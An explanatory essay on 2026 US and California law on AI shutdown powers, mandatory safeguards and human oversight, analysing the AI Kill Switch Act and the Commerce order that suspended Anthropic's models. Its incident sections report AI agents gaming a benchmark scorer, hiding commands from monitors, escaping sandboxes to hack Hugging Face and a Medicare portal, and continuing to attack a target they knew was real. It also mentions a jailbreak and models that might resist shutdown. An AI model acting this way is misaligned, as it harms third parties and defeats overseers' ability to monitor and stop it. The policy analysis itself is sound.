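# Emergency powers, mandatory safeguards and human oversight in the law of frontier AI

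## The three directions and the events that raised them

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Lawmakers usually identify them by the computing power or money used to train them, or by the developer's revenue. Developers increasingly run these models as agents, which take actions such as running code or using websites as well as answering questions. Much earlier AI law in the United States dealt with particular uses, such as recruitment software and deepfakes. The newer problem is what the law should do about the model itself when an agent does something that neither its developer nor its user asked for. Governments are considering emergency intervention, mandatory safeguards and human oversight, and a single bill can contain all three.

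Emergency intervention resembles a product recall. When a regulator learns that a car's airbags explode, it can order the maker to stop selling the car and call back those already on the road. An emergency order for AI is a binding government instruction to restrict, suspend or shut down a system at once, before the ordinary procedure has run. Such an order needs a trigger, the event or finding that must exist before the order is lawful. Its effect depends on how the model is distributed. A hosted model runs on the computers of its developer or a cloud provider, and users reach it over the internet, so one company can switch it off for everybody. The developer of an open-weight model has published the trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run a copy, and an order to the developer doesn't bring those copies back.

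Mandatory safeguards are protections a developer must have in place even if its systems have never caused harm, just as a carmaker must fit brakes even if none of its cars has ever crashed. An AI developer might have to secure its test environments, report incidents, or submit to an independent audit, which is a check of its safety claims by a body it does not control. It might also have to maintain a shutdown capability, the technical and organisational ability to stop its own system. The press calls this a kill switch, which causes some confusion because people also use the phrase for the government's authority to order the stop. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes a proposal that would require certain companies to preserve the switch. That requirement is a mandatory safeguard, and it is separate from the question of who may order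 a company to use the switch.

In law, human oversight is a requirement that people be able to understand, monitor, override or stop an AI system. It does little good if the person overseeing the system is not paying attention, cannot recognise a mistake, or has too little time to react.

Lawyers also sort such measures by timing. Rules that apply before harm occurs (*ex ante* rules) bind everyone, including developers who would never have caused any, and the people drafting them have to guess what will go wrong. Powers that a government uses afterwards (*ex post*), such as fines, prosecutions and most recalls, affect only those whose products have failed, but by then somebody has usually been hurt. An emergency order falls between the two, because an official can issue it before any damage is done but only after finding that the trigger exists. Human oversight also fits neither category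 neatly, because the law establishes it beforehand and a person exercises it while the system runs.

In practice, the later powers depend on the earlier rules. A shutdown order achieves little if the developer never built the means to comply, and an official who receives no incident reports has no basis for a finding. This may be why some advocates ask for both. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a roadmap from the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, that combines mandatory incident reporting and liability rules with government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

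### Legal instruments and legal status

The type of legal instrument used to make a rule determines who has to obey it and how easily it can be revoked. A statute can bind every developer within the legislature's jurisdiction and lasts until the legislature changes it. The United States has no comprehensive federal statute on AI, but it has a growing body of state law. According to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), Colorado, California, New York and Texas have all enacted risk-based AI rules. A federal statute could displace such laws, an effect known as pre-emption. States could still set stricter rules if Congress set a minimum standard (a floor), but not if it set a maximum (a ceiling). Citing Politico, Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, to displace only the less stringent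 state laws.

An agency rule adds detail to a statute. The legislature gives a department authority over a subject, and the department writes requirements that bind companies much as the statute does. On 16 November 2026, for instance, the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule to address a loophole through which Chinese developers rented restricted chips in overseas data centres.

Executive orders are addressed mainly to the government's own agencies. In Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, President Trump directed agencies to create a classified benchmarking process for deciding which systems count as "covered frontier models", and to write a framework giving the government access to those models in a 30-day window before wider release. A later president can revoke such an order without congressional approval.

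A government can also direct an order at a single company. In June, one government directed Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by suspending both for all users. A treaty, by contrast, binds the states that ratify it and usually applies to a developer only through those states' own laws.

Companies have also made voluntary commitments. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump under which internal and external auditors would assess safety, among other measures. Breaking a purely voluntary promise may embarrass a company, but it does not by itself violate an AI safety law.

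Four labels are enough to describe where any of these measures stands:

- *In force*: the duty applies now.
- *Enacted but not yet applicable*: lawmakers have adopted the duty, but its start date lies ahead.
- *Proposed*: the duty exists only in a bill or a draft, as with the federal AI Kill Switch Act.
- *Voluntary*: a developer may decline or withdraw without breaching a legal duty.

Each duty needs its own label, because applying one label to the whole document leads to mistakes. Executive Order 14409 is in force and federal agencies must carry it out, but the framework it required them to write is voluntary for developers. A headline saying that the president has "ordered" early government access to frontier models would therefore be only partly right.

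### What happened in 2026

The incidents that made these proposals urgent all happened while a developer was running its own agents, mostly in security tests. The agents got into computers that belonged to someone else.

The largest involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for the public. In July OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string, the "flag". One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other, which took most of the actions that followed, was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had turned off the safeguards used in its public products, and it relied on sandboxes (sealed virtual computers) to contain the models. Some of the tasks were probably unsolvable. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and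 the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another came from that group.

OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone, but on 8 July some of them began leaving notes in a shared store of software packages. Agents also used a flaw in that service to reach the internet. The best count of what followed comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two staff members of the AI evaluation organisation and one from Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents used the improvised message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents divided the work, and one sent hundreds of assignments to others.

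Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test solutions, while METR thinks they mainly wanted clues about how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to generate the flags, but they assumed that the scorer would also check how an agent had obtained its flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the campaign gained them nothing. METR's explanation seems stronger because its investigators had about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' step-by-step reasoning, whereas Hugging Face had to infer the purpose from traces of the attack. On either account, no person had told the agents to carry out the attack, and some continued after they had identified it in their own reasoning as outside their task.

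The damage at Hugging Face was real but limited. The agents ran code on dozens of its servers, took credentials and, according to OpenAI's technical report, downloaded four private code repositories. The company had to rebuild machines and replace credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. The company's later reconstruction, reproduced in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), found that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a related benchmark. The agents also read some operational records of search queries. OpenAI states that its own customers' data and its products were unaffected, although agents gained administrator control of one of its internal research clusters.

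This record warrants some caution. METR's team spent six days on OpenAI's premises, within a date range that OpenAI had set, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. The team also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. METR's remit did not cover the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, so the public account of that part comes from OpenAI alone. In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, an agent had disguised the command it was running. The disguises were small in scale, but the figure is a concern for any human oversight that relies on reading logs.

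Schneier, a security specialist, asked why prosecutors had not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking statute. Part of the reason is probably that the Act's central offences require intentional access to a computer, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have meant this to happen. If so, the most obvious law to apply after this kind of harm is poorly suited to it.

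OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems, at three organisations in all. Anthropic's instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open, so the models did not force their way out.

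In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 was assigned to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. In four runs the model attacked the real company, extracting credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four it eventually recognised in its reasoning that the target was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to gain further access. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the application was real.

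Anthropic regards these incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. That description is fair for the research model but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which had the relevant fact available and carried on. Anthropic warns against concluding much from three isolated cases, and an outside review was still under discussion when it published its account.

The Australian case happened on 18 June, before the attack on Hugging Face, but came to light last. An OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine asked for data from a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The portal refused some of its requests, and the agent found a way around the blocks. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, it obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names. TechRadar's *'This situation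 is obviously unacceptable'* adds that the agent wrote files to an internal server. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes the incident as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that no personal information was believed to be involved, but that the investigation was continuing. The portal is separate from the main Medicare system, which Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said was not compromised. He called the impact "relatively minor". The agent may also have visited three other government sites, apparently using only ordinary public access. OpenAI's delay in reporting the breach angered Albanese as much as the breach itself.

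The losses from these incidents were modest. The published accounts describe no injuries, interrupted public services or mass leaks of personal records. OpenAI nonetheless called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", which seems reasonable because the agents found previously unknown flaws, pooled their work and attacked a third party, all without human direction.

It is less clear whether any of this was a loss of control in the legal sense. Each law words the term differently, but it roughly means that an AI system acts against or outside what its developer or operator intended and they cannot promptly stop it. The Hugging Face agents plainly meet the first half of that description. Whether they meet the second depends on the wording. OpenAI shut the tests down once its staff understood what was happening, but for days they had not known there was anything to stop. The July events might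 not count if the law required the developer to be unable to stop the system, but they would if it required a failure to stop it in time.

The main model in the Hugging Face attack raises a similar difficulty, because a recall applies to something on the market and this was a research model that was never going to be sold. A law that covered only released models would have missed it. Legislators, companies and campaigners who have read the same incident reports still disagree about who may stop or constrain such a system, on what finding, and when.

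## The case for a statutory power to shut systems down

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) to settle those questions by statute. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) argues first that no law requires the developers of the most powerful models to keep a working means of intervening when a model behaves dangerously. OpenAI was able to end its tests in July, but according to the sponsors, it would have broken no law if it had lacked the means to do so.

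The sponsors also complain that the government lacks a proper shutdown procedure of its own. Lieu wants federal officials to have clear authority to shut down a rogue model and a clear process for doing so. His office cites the June order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5, saying the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to issue it.

Some supporters add a commercial argument. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, compares shutdown controls to the brakes that allow a car to go fast, and expects developers with good controls to win customers that their competitors can't. If he is right, developers already have a reason to build the controls, and a mandate matters mainly for developers who disagree with him. A better argument for a government power is that a developer loses revenue and annoys customers by switching off a popular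 model, while leaving it on may harm third parties such as Hugging Face.

No developer is known to have refused to stop its agents in the 2026 incidents, but OpenAI and Anthropic failed to notice the incidents in time. These events support a duty to monitor and report more directly than they support a power to order shutdowns. The case for that power depends on the possibility that a future developer will dispute officials' view of an incident, or accept it but delay acting.

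Lieu's office also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 per cent of voters favoured requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. That result does not measure support for letting the Department of Homeland Security decide when a company must use the capability.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the draft that Lieu's office posted, would add a section to the Homeland Security Act of 2002. The Secretary of Homeland Security would run the scheme through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American computer networks.

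The bill uses dollar thresholds to define which technology and which companies it covers. The technology must be an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, priced at the market rate for cloud computing. The company must operate that technology or a system that incorporates it, offer it to third parties through a hosted service or something similar, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates' revenue. Anyone who runs or offers the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt. The Secretary would have to update both definitions, including the thresholds, within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. Each update would consider the burden on small businesses, the needs of national security and how developers release their models' trained parameters, or weights.

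A covered company would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model's output, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down altogether. It would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. Neither duty would apply until the Secretary wrote a rule, which would be due within 90 days.

Full shutdown is the most drastic of several measures in the draft. An official might start by throttling the model, which means slowing its output, restricting who can use it or reducing the computing power it runs on. The next steps would be to disable one capability, such as writing software exploits, and then to suspend the model. The draft also mentions moving an operation that depends on the model to a backup or an earlier version, so that a hospital, for example, could keep working. The draft only requires the Secretary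 to consider this graduated framework when writing the rule, along with the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, although Lieu's office says the bill would establish the framework.

The emergency power depends on the definition of a covered incident. There are four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
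- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system enters a "loss-of-control scenario", in which it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

The fourth kind is very broad. The draft gives examples, such as a system that changes its own safety restrictions or gains unauthorised access to its own weights, but the definition is not limited to these and does not require harm. Read literally, it could include a customer-service agent that starts giving refunds to close its cases faster. The main protection against overreaction is that any order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, and the Secretary would judge whether it is.

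Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a covered incident "has occurred". The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users and operators how the order might affect them, and confirm that it had complied. The department would check compliance by audit, inspection or other forensic means and send Congress a report, though the draft sets no deadline for it.

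The bill's supporters describe this trigger differently. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, says that the government could act when a deployed system poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI describes a power to order a shutdown when a serious incident occurs, which is closer to the draft. The draft uses the phrase "credible risk" only in the passage on the graduated framework that the Secretary must consider.

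The Secretary can order a shutdown only after an incident, but three of the four kinds of incident involve no harm. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* describes an order that follows when a deployed model causes catastrophic harm. The Secretary could also order a model shut down for hiding its actions from a monitor, before it hurt anyone.

A dangerous ability, however, is not an incident under the bill. In the Anthropic case, Lieu's office says the problem with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was how advanced their hacking capabilities were. If officials had no other ground for acting in June, the bill would not have authorised them to order a shutdown, and they would still have needed the export law.

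### Appeals, duration and fines

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in effect in the meantime. The Secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. A company that used its full 48 hours could therefore wait until a week after the order for a reply. The company could also petition the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit within 60 days of the order. The draft sets no deadline for the court's decision.

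The draft also sets no expiry date for the order and does not oblige the Secretary to review it, or to lift it once the danger has passed. Both time limits for a challenge run from the day of the order, so a company that took three months to repair its model would miss them. It could still write to the Secretary, but the draft gives it no right to an answer.

For most violations the Secretary could impose a fine of up to $2 million a day, after notice and a hearing. For violations of the emergency provisions, including refusal to obey an order, the maximum would be $20 million a day. After 25 days at that rate, the fines would total $500 million, which is the annual revenue that brings a company under the bill and therefore a full year's qualifying revenue for the smallest company covered. A company that earned $50 billion a year from the technology might be willing to pay the same amount,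 since it would be only 1 per cent of that revenue. The Secretary could also refer the matter to the Attorney General to seek a court order.

A clause about minor faults could undermine the fines. Under the draft, a violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. The clause makes no exception for emergency orders. A developer whose off switch failed when the Secretary ordered its use might therefore owe nothing if it repaired the switch within a month, although the fine for 30 days at the higher rate would otherwise be $600 million. The sponsors probably meant to forgive paperwork errors and small bugs, but a broken shutdown mechanism is the failure the bill is supposed to prevent.

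### Applying the definitions to the Hugging Face breach

Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems caused by the Hugging Face breach, but the Secretary probably could not have issued an order in response to that breach.

Leaving aside the testing exclusion, the conduct fits two of the four kinds of incident. OpenAI had not set the goal of attacking an outside company, so the attack looks like a loss-of-control scenario. Some agents also disguised their commands, which may count as concealment from a monitoring mechanism. The other two kinds do not apply, because the losses were far too small and no agent is known to have sabotaged a shutdown instruction.

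The exclusion for testing is the biggest obstacle. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* and MacKenzie's *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act* both describe the attack as happening during an evaluation, so a lawyer for OpenAI could argue that everything the agents did was part of a structured test and therefore exempt.

The government would reply that the test legally ended once the activity left the sandbox. Nobody had designed an exercise on Hugging Face's servers, and the draft defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", which this no longer was. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the draft does not define. If Congress required a controlled environment only for red-teaming, it may have meant the wider category to include tests without one. A court could accept either reading, since the government's fits the bill's purpose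 better but the company's has decent support in the wording. Congress could remove the doubt by limiting the exclusion to events whose effects stay inside the test environment.

A second difficulty is that a company is a covered entity only if it makes "such technology" available to third parties. The research model that took most of the actions was never available outside OpenAI, so if the bill applies model by model, OpenAI was not a covered entity with respect to that model. On a broader reading, OpenAI qualifies because of its commercial models, and every sufficiently expensive system it operates then counts as covered technology. The definition of covered technology supports this reading because it mentions only computing cost, but the repeated phrase "such technology" in the definition of a covered entity weighs against it.

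The revenue test raises the same question for every developer. A model released in 2026 earned nothing in 2025. If the $500 million must come from that model alone, as Tom's Hardware appears to assume, no new model could fall under the bill in its first calendar year. Suppose a developer releases a model in February and earns $2 billion from it by December. The bill would first apply to that model the following January, when a successor might already have replaced it and started its own exempt year. On this reading, the bill would tend to miss the newest models, which people know least about.

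Counting revenue from all of a company's covered systems together would be more sensible. The Secretary could probably do this through the power to update the definitions, but a sentence in the statute would be safer, because the Secretary would have 90 days to write the first rule, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face within about a week.

The government could have ordered OpenAI to act if it had won all three arguments, but losing any one of them might have left it with no power over the model that did most of the damage. In any case, OpenAI ended the tests before it told the public about them, so an order made after the announcement would have stopped little.

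### Was the bill a rushed reaction?

The posted draft of the bill is stamped 13 July 2026, and OpenAI did not disclose its models' role in the attack until the week of 20 July. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) notes that the bill came only days after the disclosure, and a critic could fairly ask whether two politicians had seen a headline and reached for a dramatic remedy. The dates show that the disclosure cannot have prompted the draft, though the sponsors' announcement makes it obvious that they used the incident to promote their bill.

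The date may also explain why the bill fits the breach so badly. In mid-July it was reasonable to assume that tests were safe and that developers should be free to provoke bad behaviour in them without fear of a government order. Without some exclusion, a developer would generate covered incidents every week by looking hard for concealment or sabotage, and could avoid them by not looking. In the Hugging Face breach, however, the test was not contained. If anything, the sponsors reacted too little, because they had ten days between the date stamp and the bill's introduction, and the draft on Lieu's website still has the broad exclusion.

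### Kennedy's bill and Paul's objection

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed a more modest measure, the AI Emergency Button Act. By his description in Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States would have to give it a kill switch, and the company would decide when to use it. The bill would therefore mandate a safeguard but not provide for emergency shutdown orders. It would help if a developer wanted to stop a model but could not, a danger that Kennedy connects with AI systems that improve themselves, but not if the developer was able to stop the model and chose not to.

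On 16 September 2026 Kennedy sought unanimous consent, a procedure that lets the Senate advance a bill quickly if no senator objects. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. He argued that Congress should understand the technology before imposing broad requirements, and that an open-ended mandate might extend to search engines and medical software. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into the analysis of drug prescriptions. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI instead, but Kennedy rejected it as another delay.

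The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’* reports that Paul "officially killed" the attempt. However, one senator's objection blocks only fast-track passage, and the Senate never voted on the bill's merits. Kennedy called the bill imperfect but necessary because, he said, his colleagues would otherwise never get round to the subject.

Paul's question about doctors is worth asking of any kill-switch bill. The House bill's thresholds partly address it, since few makers of prescribing software earn $500 million from a model that cost $100 million to train. But such software may run on another company's model, and an order against that model would stop the software too. The options for throttling and backup systems are therefore important, and leaving them to the Secretary is a weakness of H.R. 9917.

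### California's executive order and the November recommendations

Lau and colleagues expect that states may move faster than Congress, and the most developed proposal for a shutdown power comes from a state. Governor Gavin Newsom of California came to support the idea late. In 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to keep the ability to shut them down fully, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. The bill would also have required outside audits and made liability clearer. In 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents.

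On 18 September 2026 Newsom returned to the idea with an executive order. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that he directed two state agencies to recommend, by 16 November, how the law might require companies to install a kill switch, though the order did not itself require one. The agencies were also to consider placing outside evaluators in AI companies, requiring independent checks of the companies' safety frameworks, and widening the duty to report incidents. SB 53 requires a report only when somebody has died or been injured or a catastrophic risk has materialised, so it may well not have covered the summer's hacking incidents. Newsom also told agencies to speed up the implementation of two laws he had just signed, SB 813 on independent verification organisations and AB 1405 on a public register of AI auditors.

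The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came from the state's Government Operations Agency, which consulted the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Newsom released the recommendations on 18 November, and they go well beyond the kill-switch study he had ordered.

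California's proposed shutdown power has a different trigger from the federal one. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials could act on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that humans would lose control, without having to show that an incident had already occurred. This would cover a case like Fable 5 if the evidence of danger were strong enough, but officials would have to make a prediction, which is harder for a court to check than a past event.

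The experts attached limits that H.R. 9917 lacks. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and rescind a shutdown order once the imminent danger passed. An order would take effect at once, as under the federal bill, though a developer could ask a court for a temporary injunction. After every order, the Office of Emergency Services would investigate and update its safety guidance.

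The developer would act first. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes a state power for cases in which a company refuses to contain its system. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* says the state could also step in when a company is unable to act. A company that has lost control of a system may be willing to stop it but unable to, and an order would then be useful mainly if it also bound others, such as the cloud provider.

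To prepare for this, the experts in Al Bayan's report would have developers draw up containment plans with their cloud providers for halting training, disabling agents and restricting access. Independent specialists would test the plans regularly, partly to confirm that a model could not resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. According to the report, models already running on independent outside servers would still be hard to disable, and a complete shutdown would be a last resort.

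Other recommendations would give officials more information before they had to decide whether to shut a system down. The deadline for reporting a critical safety incident would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, and to 24 hours when a catastrophe seemed imminent. H.R. 9917 would keep 15 days at the federal level, which is hard to reconcile with an emergency power because officials could learn of an incident two weeks after the company did. Independent testing in California would cover training and development as well as deployment. Testers would therefore examine research models like the one in the Hugging Face attack before anybody decided whether to release them.

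Auditors would need state licences, which they could lose if they lacked independence or expertise. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the AI companies, according to CalMatters. The experts suggest the state might assign auditors so that companies no longer choose their own. They would also extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, and add a surcharge to auditors' fees to pay for CalCompute, a public cloud computing project.

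The most ambitious recommendation would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they devote to automating AI research. Unlike a shutdown order, such a cap could restrict a line of research before any model had misbehaved.

Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, promised to work quickly with the legislature to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, was encouraged by progress on issues such as independent evaluation, but he did not endorse the shutdown power in the remarks CalMatters reported. According to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), Newsom wants Congress and Trump to adopt the framework,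 which is not yet binding, or treat it as a minimum standard. California's legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, but until they pass one, the state will have no authority to order the kind of immediate shutdown its experts propose.

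## The case for using powers governments already hold

California would need a new law before it could order a shutdown. Officials in Washington argue that the federal government could order one under existing law, because the president already has broad national security powers and an agency can use some of them within hours.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has argued that the US government can use its existing powers to keep AI labs in line. He is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that Trump set up in October 2026. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that he told The Information that export controls were an appropriate way to do this. He cited earlier limits on exporting encryption and on foreign nationals' use of certain technologies, and said the executive branch had many other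 tools, including the Justice Department. He also said people could count on Trump to "act with urgency should there ever be a real issue".

SBS's *백악관 SIF 공동의장 "정부 비협조 AI 기업 제어할 것"* reports that Michael compared developers who ask for new rules to drunk drivers who want somebody else to stop the car. The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws* quotes him warning on 4 November that the "535 legislators" in Congress might write a regulation that "could kill the industry". He promised that the task force would set out, within a week or two, all the laws that already apply to AI developers. It does not appear to have done so by early December.

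Using existing powers has an advantage over new legislation. A statute has to define the danger in advance, and the definition in H.R. 9917 probably doesn't cover the Hugging Face breach. Officials with a broad existing power can respond to whatever happens without waiting for Congress to agree on a definition.

Some supporters of existing law are thinking of ordinary law, such as product liability, more than national security. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Scott Kupor, another vice chair of the task force, says companies that believe they are releasing products they cannot control should take their present legal responsibilities seriously. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor who is much more hostile to the industry, reaches a similar conclusion. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), she argues that AI companies announce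 that they are building illegally dangerous products, then ask for a special regulator and immunity from the laws against collusion.

Prosecutors have begun to prepare for such cases. On 3 December the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on how they will judge the compliance programmes of companies that develop, deploy or use AI. The memo draws on the voluntary accord that AI executives signed in September, so a company that ignores its promises about internal controls may find them harder to dismiss in a criminal investigation. But the department also said it would not act as a "general regulator" of AI, according to *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026). Prosecutions and liability claims can take months or years, so the case for relying on existing powers to stop a model immediately depends on the national security powers.

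The Super Intelligence Force has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026), so it cannot use those powers itself. An order has to come from a department that has such authority. The Commerce Department issued one in June 2026, before the task force existed.

### The Fable 5 shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Mondaq's *License To Model* describes it as essentially Mythos 5 with safeguards added for public use. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to selected organisations.

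Within days, researchers at Amazon reportedly found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and used it to make Fable 5 perform cybersecurity tasks that Anthropic had meant to block. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes the next 24 hours as a scramble.

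It ended on Friday 12 June with what ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* calls "the 5:21 PM letter". In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it now needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, says the company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic said it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real ...", and that evening it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, whose access the letter did not restrict.

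Lutnick partly relented two weeks later. In a second letter, dated 26 June, he allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 (quoted in Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The exemption also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. It did not cover Fable 5 (Mondaq, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*).

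The department then lifted the controls in return for several commitments. Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look proactively for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 would stay limited to approved American organisations. The Atlantic Council reports that Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 on 1 July, nineteen days after the order, while Rasser gives the date as 30 June. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that the government never published anything about the episode in the Federal Register, the official journal for federal rules.

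Most of the conditions have nothing to do with foreign users. In under three weeks, Commerce had used a trade rule to obtain the kind of commitments that a safety statute would normally impose. The power may also have influenced companies that never received a letter. On 26 June another developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a "small group of trusted partners". It called this a "short-term step".

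But customers around the world lost a product they had built on, with no warning and no published explanation. At the G7 summit that month, President Macron of France warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next, it would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies that rely on them.

### Anthropic's account and the government's

The government blames Anthropic for the order. According to Michael, officials learned that people could jailbreak the model, Anthropic refused to pull it back, and the company was under export controls within two hours. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that an official, possibly the same one, complained that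 the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the weakness had damaged the government's trust.

Anthropic says the danger was small because other models already on the market could do what the Amazon researchers had made Fable 5 do, and because cyber defenders routinely did such work. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. Anthropic also complained that Lutnick's letter "did not provide specific details of its national security concern". Its later statements were conciliatory, and by 23 June it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter.

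The accounts conflict less than they first appear to. The officials mainly describe how Anthropic behaved, while Anthropic describes how dangerous the jailbreak was. The company may have refused to withdraw the model because it thought the danger was small. Outsiders cannot easily judge who was right about the danger because the technical details remain unclear. It is also unclear whether anyone independent checked Amazon's claims before the government acted on them.

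The same weakness might make several products dangerous, so Anthropic's comparison with other models does not show that Fable 5 was safe, but it does raise the question of why the government singled out one company. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes speculation that officials were targeting Anthropic after an earlier quarrel with the Pentagon, during which Michael had called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "a liar" with "a god-complex". That history makes the June order, for which the government published no evidence, harder to trust, though it doesn't prove that the order was retaliation.

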